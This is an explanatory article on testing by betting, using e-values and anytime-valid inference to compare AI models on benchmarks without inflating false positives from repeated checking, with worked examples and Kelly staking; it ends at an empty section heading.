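# Testing by betting: comparing AI models with evidence that stays valid whenever you stop

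## Why does checking a model comparison as it runs cause errors?

Testing by betting is a statistical method that measures the evidence against a claim by how much money a gambler would make betting against it at fair odds. When people compare AI models, the claim is usually that a new model is no better than an old one, and the gambler bets on how the two models do on a series of test questions. The method's main attraction is that an evaluator can look at the results after every question and stop at any moment, while the chance of wrongly declaring the new model better stays below a limit chosen at the start. Ordinary significance tests do not allow this because of what they assume about how the comparison runs.

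### One score difference per question

Suppose models A and B answer the same questions from a benchmark, a standard set of questions with a fixed grading method. Each model scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its average score is its accuracy. Subtracting A's score from B's on each question gives +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. If only B is right on 15 of 100 questions and only A is right on 5, the differences average 0.10, so B's accuracy is ten percentage points higher.

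B may not really be better, because the 100 questions are only a sample. As Khosravi and Huo (2026) explain in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, the sample may represent either the complete benchmark, when the evaluator runs its questions in random order, or a wider population of questions from which the benchmark itself came. Scores also vary because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can score differently on the same questions twice. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, ran models 20 times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In nine of the runs, the ranking differed from the ranking over all 20, and every reversal was among three closely matched models.

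Accuracy also ignores how sure a model was. Many models can attach a probability to an answer, or forecast an event outright, and grading those probabilities takes a different kind of score. Let p be the stated probability and let y be 1 if the answer was right (or the event happened) and 0 if not. Two common scores, both of them penalties, so that lower is better, are:

- the Brier score, (y − p)²
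- the logarithmic score, −log p when y = 1 and −log(1 − p) when y = 0

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. If the true chance is π, the expected Brier penalty for a forecast p is π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p², which equals (p − π)² + π(1 − π) and is smallest at p = π. The absolute error |y − p| is not a proper scoring rule. If the true chance is 0.7, a forecaster minimises its expected error by stating 1.

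A proper score rewards two qualities at once, as Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, explain. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that of the answers a model gives with probability 0.7, about 70% turn out right. Sharpness means stating probabilities close to 0 or 1. Here are three invented models that each answer 14 of 20 questions correctly:

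| Model | Stated probability of being right | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 on all 20 questions | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| B | 0.9 on ten (nine right), 0.5 on ten (five right) | 0.170 | 0.509 |
| C | 0.95 on all 20 questions | 0.273 | 0.935 |

Accuracy does not distinguish A, B and C. A and B are both calibrated, but B is sharper because its confidence separates the questions it nearly always gets right from the ones where it is guessing. C is overconfident, and the logarithmic score penalizes it heavily: each wrong answer at 0.95 confidence adds a penalty of 3.00, while each right one adds only 0.05. Henzi and Ziegel warn that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, which is a good reason to pick the rule before seeing the results.

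Whichever score the evaluator picks, the comparison produces a list of score differences, and the evaluator checks whether their average is above zero by more than luck would explain.

### What an ordinary test guarantees

The null hypothesis is the claim that the evaluator tries to refute, here "model B is no more accurate than model A". The p-value is the probability of results favouring B at least as strongly as the observed ones if the null hypothesis were true. In the example above, the models disagree on 20 questions and B wins 15 of them. If the two were equally accurate, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and the probability of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses is 0.021. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is no larger than a tolerated error rate, α, which by convention is 0.05, so this result counts as significant. Because the calculation assumes the null hypothesis,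 0.021 is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) puts this misreading first among its warnings.

The false positive rate of such a test is its chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, and its power is its chance of rejecting a false one. With 20 disagreements, B needs at least 15 wins, because 14 would give a p-value of 0.058. The false positive rate is therefore 2.1%, which is under the limit. If B's true chance of winning each disagreement is 75%, it reaches 15 wins about 62% of the time, and the evaluator misses a real improvement the other 38% of the time. Asking more questions raises the power.

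All of this describes a fixed-sample test, in which the evaluator chooses the number of questions beforehand, runs all of them, and tests once. The 5% limit on false positives applies to that whole procedure. Someone who tests after 100 questions, finds p = 0.09, runs another 100 and tests again has followed a different procedure, with a different false positive rate, even if each test is calculated correctly.

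### How the errors add up

When two models have exactly equal ability, the running difference between them still drifts up and down by chance as results come in, and the p-value drifts with it. At any single moment chosen in advance, the p-value has at most a 5% chance of being at or below 0.05. But an evaluator who checks repeatedly and stops at the first significant result makes a false claim if the p-value is low at any of the checks, so the chance of a false claim can exceed 5%. Khosravi and Huo argue that stopping when the results look decisive tends to mean stopping exactly when they are wrong. The lead might well have disappeared if the run had continued, but the evaluator who stopped never finds that out.

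The size of the effect is an old result. Peter Armitage and colleagues computed it in 1969, and Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the figures for doctors who were checking their trials every few months:

| Number of checks, each at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
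| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

The false positive rate grows more slowly with repeated checks than with separate experiments. Ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time, against 19% for ten checks on one growing dataset, because each check reuses the data from earlier ones. But the rate never levels off. When two models are equal, the total of their score differences strays from zero by an amount that grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, and the test widens its threshold at the same rate. That threshold is right for any single sample size but too narrow for an endless run. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the ratio of the total to its typical size makes slowly growing swings and eventually passes any fixed limit. The problem also appears in finite samples, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) shows with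 simulations of continuously monitored online experiments, where the false positive rate had passed twice its nominal level by 10,000 observations.

Pocock's table assumes two-sided tests (a lead for either side counts), equally spaced checks, and outcomes that follow the bell curve. Questions that are simply right or wrong can give lower error rates when the evaluator checks very often. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook) reproduces figures from Armitage's group for someone who checks after every pair. With bell-curve data, the error rate reaches 19.4% after 10 pairs and 37.4% after 100. With win-or-lose data, it reaches only 5.5% after 10 and 22.7% after 100. The rate is lower because a two-sided coin-toss test cannot reach 0.05 until one model has won six pairs in a row, so the first five checks cannot produce a false positive. When an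 evaluator instead checks after batches of hundreds of questions, the total behaves much like bell-curve data, and the error rates should be close to the larger figures. Pocock reported broadly similar results for any type of outcome, and *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Skovlund, 1998) found the same 14% for five checks in 10,000 simulated trials of patient survival.

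Probability forecasts have the same problem. Henzi and Ziegel simulated two forecasters who each announce a random probability for an event, p and q, and then let the event happen with probability halfway between the two. The forecasters are equally bad under the Brier score, so any verdict that one beats the other is false. With 600 events and extra chances to stop at 150, 300 and 450, a standard t-test at the 0.05 level gave a false verdict 12% of the time. Across their simulations, the rate reached 15%. For a given number of stopping points, the excess error was the same at every sample size, so collecting more data, the usual advice for an unreliable comparison, does not help here.

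Comparing several models on one leaderboard involves more statements that could be false. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models and checked the standings 200 times. Standard methods for giving each model a range of possible ranks, all set to a 5% error rate, produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

Some Bayesian statisticians argue that the stopping rule shouldn't matter, because the probability they calculate depends only on their prior belief and the data, however the evaluator decided to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) relies on this Stopping Rule Principle to justify applying Bayesian stopping rules to language-model evaluations. The principle is sound, but it doesn't limit the rate of false announcements. With a flat prior and bell-curve data, stopping when B is 95% likely to be better is numerically the same rule as stopping when the one-sided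 p-value reaches 0.05, so across many pairs of equal models it declares a winner too often in the same way. A Bayesian can fairly reply that equal models are rare, or that a better prior would be more sceptical, but an evaluator who wants to cap false announcements whatever the prior still has to account for repeated checking.

### Where AI evaluators stop early

People most often run only part of a benchmark to save money. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) describes practitioners who run an arbitrary portion, or skip whole datasets, because long inputs and AI graders make full runs expensive. Choosing the portion in advance lowers power but doesn't raise the error rate. The error rate rises when people use the results to decide how much to run. According to Khosravi and Huo, this happens in practice with leaderboard evaluations, where people stop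 a run once the ranking seems clear.

Stopping after a fixed fraction of the tasks does not avoid this problem, because the fraction needed varies by benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays finished evaluations of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) and finds that reaching the same verdict between two agents would have taken from 15% of the tasks on AppWorld to 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems. These figures come from completed runs, and *ParEvalLayer* (2026), a similar replay analysis, notes that repeated looks at a live run would need a test built for sequential use. Stopping early can also lead to a worse choice of agent. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), a rule that stopped testing when the predicted gains became small used 16 percentage points less of the budget on SWE-bench but lowered the score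 for choosing a good agent from 0.756 to 0.614.

Preference votes are a harder case because they have no natural end. On some leaderboards, two models answer the same prompt, a person picks the better answer, and votes keep arriving for as long as the site is open. A fixed-sample test needs a planned sample size, which these leaderboards don't have, and each time somebody reads the standings and acts on them counts as a check. Ordinary leaderboards have a version of the problem too, because each new entry adds comparisons with the models already listed, as *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. In that paper's ranking on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, five of the nine pairs of neighbouring models remain unresolved under a test that allows continuous monitoring.

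During training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and test them as they go. Arviv and colleagues mention pipelines with hundreds or thousands of candidates. Testing this way can cause false positives for two separate reasons. The first is the number of tests. If a team tests 20 checkpoints once each at the 5% level against a baseline that none of them beats, it should expect up to one false positive. The second is stopping early. If the team also watches each test and stops as soon as the result looks significant, the false positive rate for every checkpoint rises above 5%. Correcting for the number of checkpoints doesn't fix this second problem.

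The last habit, adding questions when the result is unclear, looks the most innocent. Ludbrook describes laboratory scientists doing "a few more experiments" until they reach p = 0.05 or give up. Henzi and Ziegel suspect that researchers do this without noticing, when they try a method on a small part of the data and carry on only if it looks promising. One extension does modest damage, but an open-ended series of them does serious harm. If an evaluator always doubled an inconclusive run and tested again, the false positive rate would rise from 5% to 8%, Pocock's figure for two checks. Extending only the near misses gives a rate between the two.

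Evaluators could in principle keep the false positive rate at 5% by not looking at the results until the run ends. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) dismisses this remedy as unenforceable, and it would also waste compute when the answer is clear early. Evaluators can instead schedule the checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each one, or replace the p-value with a measure such as the e-value (the gambler's winnings), which stays valid however often they check.

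## How can a bet measure evidence?

An e-value is the result of a bet against a null hypothesis. The hypothesis gives probabilities for what will happen, and those probabilities set a fair price for any payoff that depends on the outcome, namely the payoff's expected value. Shafer (2021), in *Testing by betting*, builds a test on that price. The evaluator picks a payoff that can never be negative, buys it at the fair price before seeing the outcome, and afterwards divides the payoff by the price to get the e-value. If the null hypothesis is true, no such bet has an expected profit, so an evaluator who multiplies the money by 50 either got very lucky or has good evidence against the hypothesis. Shafer thinks play money is enough, because the bet is only meant to make a point.

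### A single bet

Suppose models A and B disagree on a question, meaning exactly one of them is right. If they are equally accurate, B is right with probability ½. An evaluator who suspects that B is better pays 1 for a bet that returns 1.5 if B is right and 0.5 if A is right. The expected return is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1, so the price is fair. If B is less accurate and is right with probability θ < ½, the expected return is 0.5 + θ, which is less than 1. The bet therefore tests the whole null hypothesis that B is no more accurate than A, because the evaluator can't expect to profit if that hypothesis is true.

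An e-value is any nonnegative quantity E whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true:

𝔼[E] ≤ 1

The "e" stands for both "evidence" and "expectation", according to Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, a survey of the field. A large E is evidence against the null hypothesis because of Markov's inequality. Let c be any positive number. Since E is never negative, it is always at least as large as a quantity that equals c when E ≥ c and 0 otherwise, and that smaller quantity has expected value c × P(E ≥ c). So c × P(E ≥ c) ≤ 𝔼[E] ≤ 1, and therefore

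P(E ≥ c) ≤ 1/c

If the null hypothesis is true, the e-value will be 20 or more at most 5% of the time. Without using a fixed cutoff, Shafer suggests that multiplying the money bet by 5 deserves attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might settle the matter.

The most important e-values are likelihood ratios. Let p(x) be the probability of outcome x under the null hypothesis and q(x) its probability under some rival hypothesis. The ratio q(x)/p(x) measures how much better the rival predicted what happened, and its expected value under the null hypothesis is

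Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1

Conversely, if a payoff E(x) has expected value exactly 1, then E(x) × p(x) is nonnegative and adds up to 1 over all outcomes, so it is a probability distribution. Shafer calls this distribution the bet's implied alternative. For the bet above, it gives B a probability of 1.5 × ½ = 0.75 and A a probability of 0.5 × ½ = 0.25, so the evaluator is in effect betting that B wins three disagreements out of four.

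An ordinary significance test is also an all-or-nothing bet. In the earlier example, the models disagreed on 20 questions, and the evaluator rejected the null hypothesis if B won at least 15, which has probability 0.0207 when the models are equal. A bet that pays 48.3 in that case and 0 otherwise has a fair price of 1. The evaluator multiplies the money by about 48 if B wins 15 questions, but loses it all if B wins 14 and then has nothing left to bet on further questions.

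Shafer uses three invented cases to compare this kind of test with a graded bet. In each, a single measurement follows a bell curve with standard deviation 10. The null hypothesis puts the mean at 0, and the evaluator has a specific alternative mean in mind.

| Alternative mean | Measurement | p-value | Test at the 5% level | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.001 | rejects | 1.34 |
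| 37 | 16.5 | 0.0495 | rejects | 0.48 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.31 | does not reject | 0.37 |

With an alternative mean of 37, the test rejects the null hypothesis even though the measurement is slightly closer to 0 than to 37, and the gambler who bet on 37 loses half the money. With an alternative mean of 1, the two hypotheses are so alike that no measurement is likely to separate them, and the gambler gains little. A defender of p-values can rightly reply that a measurement three standard deviations from 0 is still a good reason to doubt the null hypothesis. The likelihood ratio of 1.34 shows only that a mean of 1 explains the measurement little better than 0.

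A losing bet is weak evidence for the null hypothesis, because the bet may have been badly chosen. In *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) simulated a coin with a 55% chance of heads, but bet against fairness as if the chance were 80%. In 500 runs of 300 tosses, the bet never grew to 20 times its stake.

### A game with three players

Shafer and the mathematician Vladimir Vovk extend the single bet into a game that can go on for as long as results arrive. Skeptic starts with wealth W = 1, and each round has three moves:

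1. Forecaster states probabilities for the next outcome.
2. Skeptic chooses a nonnegative payoff whose expected value under those probabilities equals Skeptic's current wealth, and buys it.
3. Reality produces the outcome, and whatever the payoff is worth becomes Skeptic's new wealth.

Every player sees every move. When an evaluator compares two models, Forecaster represents the null hypothesis, the evaluator plays Skeptic, and the graded answers are Reality's moves.

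Forecaster does not need a plan for the whole sequence. In Shafer's example, a weather forecaster decides each day, on a whim, whether to forecast rain or temperature. Someone who turns $1 into $1,000 by betting against these forecasts for a year or two, without ever risking more than the original dollar, has convincing evidence that the forecaster is bad. Shafer points out in *On Testing by Imaginary Betting* that the forecaster could also be an AI system. A language model that estimates the chances of news events as people ask about them fits the game, even though nobody could write down a joint probability distribution for all the questions it will get.

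Forecaster may also offer less than full probabilities. Let dₙ be the difference between B's score and A's on question n, somewhere between −1 and 1. The claim that B is no better says only that the expected difference is at most zero, and this permits one kind of bet:

Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ × (1 + λₙdₙ), with λₙ between 0 and 1

Here λₙ is the stake, which the evaluator fixes before seeing the result (the next section explains how to choose it). A stake of 0.5 gives the bet above, where wealth grows by half when only B is right and shrinks by half when only A is right. Wealth doesn't change when the models tie on a question.

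Game-theoretic probability defines "improbable" with this game. An event has probability at most 1/c if Skeptic has a strategy that starts with 1, never goes into debt, and ends with at least c whenever the event happens. For example, if Forecaster calls a coin fair, Skeptic can stake everything on heads for ten tosses and hold 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if all ten come up heads. Ten heads in a row therefore has probability at most 1/1,024, which is also the ordinary answer. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that the betting definition and ordinary probability agree in general when Forecaster has a full probability distribution. Shafer and Vovk take betting as the definition so that "improbable" still has a meaning when Forecaster has no such distribution.

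The definition also deals with a problem in Augustin Cournot's principle, the rule that an event of very small probability will not happen. Statisticians have long relied on this rule, even though every lottery draw picks a ticket that was very unlikely to win. In the game, a winning ticket discredits the lottery only if Skeptic bet on that ticket before the draw.

### Why wealth of 20 is enough at any moment

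If the null hypothesis is true, each bet multiplies wealth by a factor whose expected value is at most 1, whatever has happened so far. Given the results up to question n − 1, the expected value of Wₙ is therefore at most Wₙ₋₁. A process with this property is called a supermartingale, or a martingale if the expected value always equals Wₙ₋₁. A nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 is a test martingale. The stake may depend in any way on past results, and the evaluator may change strategy halfway. The property fails only if the stake depends on the result being bet on.

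Ville's inequality follows in a few lines. Choose any number of questions N. Let the gambler play until wealth first reaches 20 and then stake nothing on the remaining questions. Staking nothing is also a fair bet, so the expected final wealth is still at most 1. In every run where wealth touched 20 at some point, the gambler holds at least 20 at the end, and by Markov's inequality this happens in at most one run in 20. The bound is the same for every N, so it also covers a run with no end. For any error rate α,

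P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Koolen and Grünwald (2022), in *Log-optimal anytime-valid E-values*, make the same point about stopping rules in general. The chance of a false rejection is at most α no matter how the evaluator decides when to stop, even if they stop as soon as wealth reaches 1/α.

When two models are equal, the gambler's wealth never reaches 20 in at least 95% of runs, even if the betting continues forever. An ordinary p-value, however, will eventually fall below 0.05 if the evaluator keeps checking. Wealth usually shrinks toward zero when the models are equal. At a stake of 0.5, each win paired with a loss multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so ten wins and ten losses reduce a starting wealth of 1 to about 0.06. The expected wealth stays at 1 only because a few lucky runs grow very large.

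In the example with 15 wins and 5 losses, the same stake gives a wealth of 1.5¹⁵ × 0.5⁵ = 13.7. An evaluator who planned to reject at 20 cannot do so yet, even though the fixed-sample p-value was 0.021. A later section measures this loss of power. But the evaluator can ask more questions, and if B wins the next disagreement, wealth rises to 20.5 and the evaluator can reject. Adding questions when a result is unclear invalidates an ordinary test, but it is harmless here because it only means that the gambler keeps betting.

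The guarantee holds only if the evaluator chooses each bet before seeing its result. A stake of 0.5 gives the largest final wealth for 15 wins in 20, and an evaluator who chose it after counting the wins would report the same 13.7, but the guarantee wouldn't apply. Polson and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of a fair coin, checking after every toss, for up to 500 tosses, and stopping if the ratio reached 20. When they fixed the alternative in advance (65% heads), they falsely rejected fairness in 4.2% of the runs. When they instead used whichever alternative best fitted the tosses at each check, they did so in 22.5%. The first figure is below 5% partly because wealth moves in jumps and usually lands above 20 rather than exactly on it.

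Evaluators can also cheat by hiding results. In the Royal Statistical Society's discussion of Shafer's paper, Philip Dawid gave the example of someone who tosses a coin many times and reports only the tosses up to the point where heads were furthest ahead. Shafer requires that nobody pretend to have stopped earlier than they did. An evaluator may stop when ahead, but may not keep betting, lose, and then report the earlier score.

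### When the null hypothesis covers many possibilities

A null hypothesis is composite if it includes more than one probability distribution. "B is no more accurate than A" is composite because it allows B to win any share of disagreements up to 50%. A single bet was enough above because a bet that is fair at 50% has an expected loss at every lower percentage, but for some composite nulls no single bet works.

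Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model's accuracy stays constant at some unknown level. A fair payoff can be worth at most 1 after a right answer, because the level could be close to 100%, and at most 1 after a wrong answer, because it could be close to 0%. So a payoff that is fair at every level cannot make money.

The solution is to play many games at once on the same outcomes, one against each distribution in the null hypothesis, and to report the smallest wealth among them. If the null hypothesis is true, one of those distributions is the true one, and the wealth in the game against it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. The smallest wealth never exceeds the wealth in that game, so its chance of reaching 20 is also at most 5%. This minimum is an e-process, meaning it is an e-value at every possible stopping time. In Shafer's terms, someone who makes a large profit against each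 of several forecasters has discredited them all.

In the constant-accuracy example, the evaluator bets before the run that the model will be right 90% of the time on the first 20 questions and 50% of the time on the next 20. The model then gets 18 of the first 20 right and 10 of the next 20. The evaluator's wealth against each constant accuracy is the likelihood of these results under its prediction divided by their likelihood under that constant. The wealth is smallest, about 59, against a constant accuracy of 70%, the model's overall average, so the evaluator can reject every constant accuracy at the 5% level.

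Ramdas and colleagues show that for every e-process, each distribution in the null hypothesis has a test martingale that the e-process never exceeds. Polson and colleagues use "e-process" more narrowly, for nonnegative supermartingales, and they list taking the minimum among the operations that destroy validity. That appears to be a mistake, because the minimum of several valid measures of evidence never exceeds any of them, so it cannot produce false alarms more often than they do.

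### Combining e-values

Evaluators can multiply successive e-values as long as each new bet is fair given everything that came before. If a team obtains an e-value of 4 on one set of questions and then 6 on a fresh set, its combined e-value is 24, as if it had staked all its winnings from the first bet on the second. The combined e-value is still valid if the team ran the second set because the first looked promising. Ramdas and colleagues describe medical researchers who combine clinical trials this way and use the running product to decide whether to start another.

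Multiplying two e-values from the same data doesn't give a valid e-value. For example, squaring the payoff on a single disagreement gives 2.25 or 0.25, which average 1.25, above the limit of 1. Averaging still works, because if two quantities each have expected value at most 1, so does their average, however closely they depend on each other. With equal weights, e-values of 4 and 6 from two analyses of the same questions combine to 5. The evaluator has to choose the weights before looking at the data.

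Reporting only the larger of two e-values is invalid, as an example from Polson and colleagues shows. One gambler stakes everything on heads and another stakes everything on tails. After one toss, one of them has doubled their money, so the larger e-value is always 2, even if the coin is fair. The average of the two is 1, as it should be. Ramdas and colleagues call trying many bets and publishing the best one "e-hacking", and warn that using e-values does not prevent it.

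Averaging also shows how to weigh evidence from testing many candidates. Shafer imagines a scientist who tries 20 factors at the 5% level and finds an effect only with the last. This is like betting $1 on each factor, losing the first 19 bets, and getting back $20 on the last. The scientist has only broken even, so the tests together provide no evidence of an effect. The same arithmetic applies to a team that tests 20 checkpoints of a model in training with all-or-nothing bets. Shafer adds that graded bets can do better when the early tries were promising, since several scores slightly above 1 can multiply into a respectable score.

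Readers who prefer p-values can have one that survives constant checking:

pₜ = 1 / (highest wealth up to time t)

This p-value falls to u only if wealth has reached 1/u, and by Ville's inequality the chance that this ever happens under a true null hypothesis is at most u. If the gambler with 13.7 was never richer, the anytime-valid p-value is 0.073. The highest wealth so far is not an e-value, however, because the gambler may have since lost some of that money. An evaluator who wants to combine results with later ones should carry forward the current wealth.

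### Where the idea came from

Ville published his inequality in 1939, in a critique of Richard von Mises's theory of probability. Von Mises held that, in a truly random sequence, no system for choosing when to bet can improve a gambler's chances. Ville replaced this with a stronger condition, that no gambler risking a fixed sum should be able to grow rich without limit, even by varying the size and side of the bets. He was interested in infinite sequences and did not propose a statistical test.

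Abraham Wald arrived at a similar calculation in the 1940s while working on a practical problem. His sequential probability ratio test updates the likelihood ratio of two hypotheses after each observation. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the ratio rises to an upper limit, accepts it if the ratio falls to a lower one, and otherwise continues. For a false positive rate of 5% and power of 80%, the limits are about 16 and 0.21. The upper limit can be lower than 20 because losing runs end with some money left. Under the null hypothesis the expected final ratio is 1, and the 95% of runs that end near 0.21 account for 0.2 of it, which leaves 0.8 for the 5% that end near 16. This works only if the tester stops at the lower limit. If the tester continued past it and still rejected at 16, the false positive rate would be limited only by Ville's bound of 1/16, or 6.25%.

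In the 1960s Herbert Robbins and Donald Darling removed the lower limit from Wald's test. In their "tests of power one", the tester never accepts the null hypothesis and may continue indefinitely. If the null hypothesis is false, the tester is certain to reject it eventually, and if it is true, the test most likely never ends. Betting tests are closer to these than to Wald's, because the tester needs no stopping rule.

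Shafer and Vovk published their first book on game-theoretic probability in 2001, but Ramdas and colleagues describe anytime-valid methods as a small niche until about 2017. The field had lacked a general way to handle composite null hypotheses, and several proposals then appeared almost at once. Work on e-values in their current form took off in 2019, with papers by Vovk and Ruodu Wang and by Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen. Shafer presented the betting argument to the Royal Statistical Society in 2020. The reception was friendly, but Dawid feared that scientists would find betting unfamiliar and a little disreputable, and Barbara Osimani doubted that it is any easier to understand than the methods it would replace.

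### E-values, p-values and Bayes factors

A p-value of 0.05 is much weaker evidence than an e-value of 1/0.05 = 20. If B wins 17 of the 20 disagreements, the p-value is 0.0013, and 1 divided by it is 776. To win 776, the evaluator would have had to bet everything on "at least 17 wins" before seeing the results. A p-value always uses the threshold that the data happened to reach, so its reciprocal has an infinite expected value under the null hypothesis and must be shrunk to be a valid e-value.

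Shafer prefers to convert a p-value to an e-value with 1/√p − 1 because the formula is easy to remember. It turns 0.05 into 3.5, 0.01 into 9 and 0.001 into about 31, so an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of roughly 0.002. Shafer regards the choice among the many valid conversions as arbitrary. *There are natural scores* (2021), a published comment on the paper, argues that a study's goals can justify a particular conversion, such as the natural logarithm of 1/p, which measures information. That score gives 3.0 for a p-value of 0.05, close to Shafer's figure, but only 6.9 for 0.001, so the choice matters mainly for strong results.

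Bayes factors are closely related to e-values. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the alternative hypothesis divided by its probability under the null hypothesis, each averaged over the possible parameter values, weighted by a prior distribution. If the null hypothesis is a single distribution, every Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio and therefore an e-value, whatever prior the analyst puts on the alternative. A badly chosen prior makes the evidence grow slowly but doesn't raise the false positive rate.

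With a composite null hypothesis, a Bayes factor may not be an e-value. Suppose B's chance θ of winning a disagreement is equally likely to be anywhere from ½ to 1 under the alternative, and anywhere from 0 to ½ under the null hypothesis. B then wins the first disagreement with probability 0.75 under the alternative and 0.25 under the null hypothesis, so the Bayes factor is 3 if B wins and 1/3 if B loses. If the models are equal, its expected value is (3 + 1/3)/2 = 1.67, but an e-value's can be at most 1. The Bayes factor's expected value is 1 only when averaged over the null hypothesis's prior, where the many cases in which B is clearly worse offset the case where the models are equal. Stopping when the Bayes factor reaches 20 is in effect the flat-prior stopping rule from the previous section, and it produces the same excess of false winners.

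Polson and colleagues accept this and still put the likelihood ratio, including its Bayesian form, at the centre. They separate three questions: how to represent evidence, whether it keeps its error guarantee, and when to act on it. For an analyst who makes coherent predictions and judges them by the logarithmic score, they prove that the best decision rule is a cutoff on the likelihood ratio. Other e-values can be valid and useless, the simplest being a gambler who never bets and always has 1. Ville's inequality certifies any cutoff without saying which one is sensible. In their account the best cutoff is

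c = (prior odds in favour of the null hypothesis) × (cost of a false positive / cost of a missed improvement)

If a false announcement is four times as bad as a missed improvement and the hypotheses start out equally likely, the evaluator should act once the evidence reaches 4, well below 20. If the null hypothesis instead starts out nine times as likely as the alternative, the cutoff is 36.

The case for e-values is that this rule needs inputs evaluators often lack. People who read a public leaderboard do not share a prior or a set of costs, but a cap on false positives means the same thing to all of them. Ramdas and colleagues agree that planned peeking is not a problem for a Bayesian whose prior expresses real beliefs. They warn about the default priors that analysts adopt for convenience when the null hypothesis is composite. They also point out that many testing problems have no likelihood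 ratio, because the null hypothesis doesn't specify how probable each outcome is. For example, the claim that one model's average score is no higher than another's specifies only that the average difference is zero or less, which is enough for a bet on the score difference.

For most comparisons of AI models, the e-value therefore seems safer to report. Bayesian reasoning is still useful before the run, when the evaluator's beliefs about how much better B might be can guide the bet, and afterwards, when someone has to decide whether a wealth of 20 justifies the cost of switching models.

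## How much should be staked on each result?

Any stake that the evaluator fixes before seeing the result keeps the error guarantee, but a badly chosen stake can make the test much slower. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) presents a method for certifying that AI agents meet a reliability target and reports its speed at different stakes. The false positive rate stayed under its limit across the whole permitted range, but the average time to certify an agent was 14.6 missions at a stake of 1.2375 and 403.9 at a stake of 0.125.

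### Kelly's rule

Suppose the evaluator knows that model B wins a share θ of its disagreements with model A. A stake of λ multiplies wealth by 1 + λ when B wins and by 1 − λ when A wins. Because wealth multiplies, its logarithm adds up, and by the law of large numbers the logarithm settles into steady growth. The growth rate is the expected increase in log wealth per disagreement:

g(λ) = θ log(1 + λ) + (1 − θ) log(1 − λ)

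Its slope is θ/(1 + λ) − (1 − θ)/(1 − λ). Setting this to zero gives θ(1 − λ) = (1 − θ)(1 + λ), and therefore

λ = 2θ − 1

This is Kelly's rule, named after John Kelly, who published it in 1956 in work on the capacity of communication channels. If the models are equal, the stake is zero.

For θ = 0.65, the best stake is 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30, so wealth grows by a factor of 1.3 after a win and shrinks by a factor of 0.7 after a loss. The growth rate is 0.65 × log 1.3 + 0.35 × log 0.7 = 0.1705 − 0.1248 = 0.0457. To reach 20, the evaluator must gain log 20 = 3.00 in log wealth, which takes 3.00/0.0457 ≈ 66 disagreements on average. The true average is two or three higher because wealth usually lands somewhat above 20. Other stakes do worse:

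| Stake | Growth rate | Wealth after 65 wins in 100 | Results needed to reach 20 (log 20 ÷ growth rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0251 | 12 | 119 |
| 0.20 | 0.0404 | 57 | 74 |
| 0.30 | 0.0457 | 97 | 66 |
| 0.50 | 0.0210 | 8 | 143 |
| 0.90 | −0.3887 | about 10⁻¹⁷ | about four runs in five never get there |

The gambler who stakes 0.9 is right that B is better but still loses nearly everything. Each loss leaves a tenth of the money, and recovering takes almost four wins, but B wins fewer than two disagreements for each one it loses. Yet the average wealth of such gamblers grows by 27% per result and reaches 24 billion after 100 results, because a tiny number of them have very lucky runs. This is why the rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and not expected wealth. Someone who maximised expected wealth would stake everything each time, which Ramdas and colleagues call "betting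 the farm", and would lose it all at the first loss.

The statistician Leo Breiman showed in 1961 that Kelly's rule also minimises the expected time to reach a target wealth, in the limit of very high targets. This is only approximately true at a target of 20. An evaluator with a fixed deadline may prefer other stakes, as a later section explains.

Kelly's bet is also the likelihood ratio from the previous section, since 1.3 = 0.65/0.5 and 0.7 = 0.35/0.5. Its growth rate equals the relative entropy between a 65% chance and an even one, a standard measure of how quickly data can tell two distributions apart. When θ is close to ½, this is roughly (2θ − 1)²/2, so halving B's margin requires about four times as many results. Reaching 20 takes about 23 disagreements at a win share of 75% and about 600 at 55%.

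### When the win share is unknown

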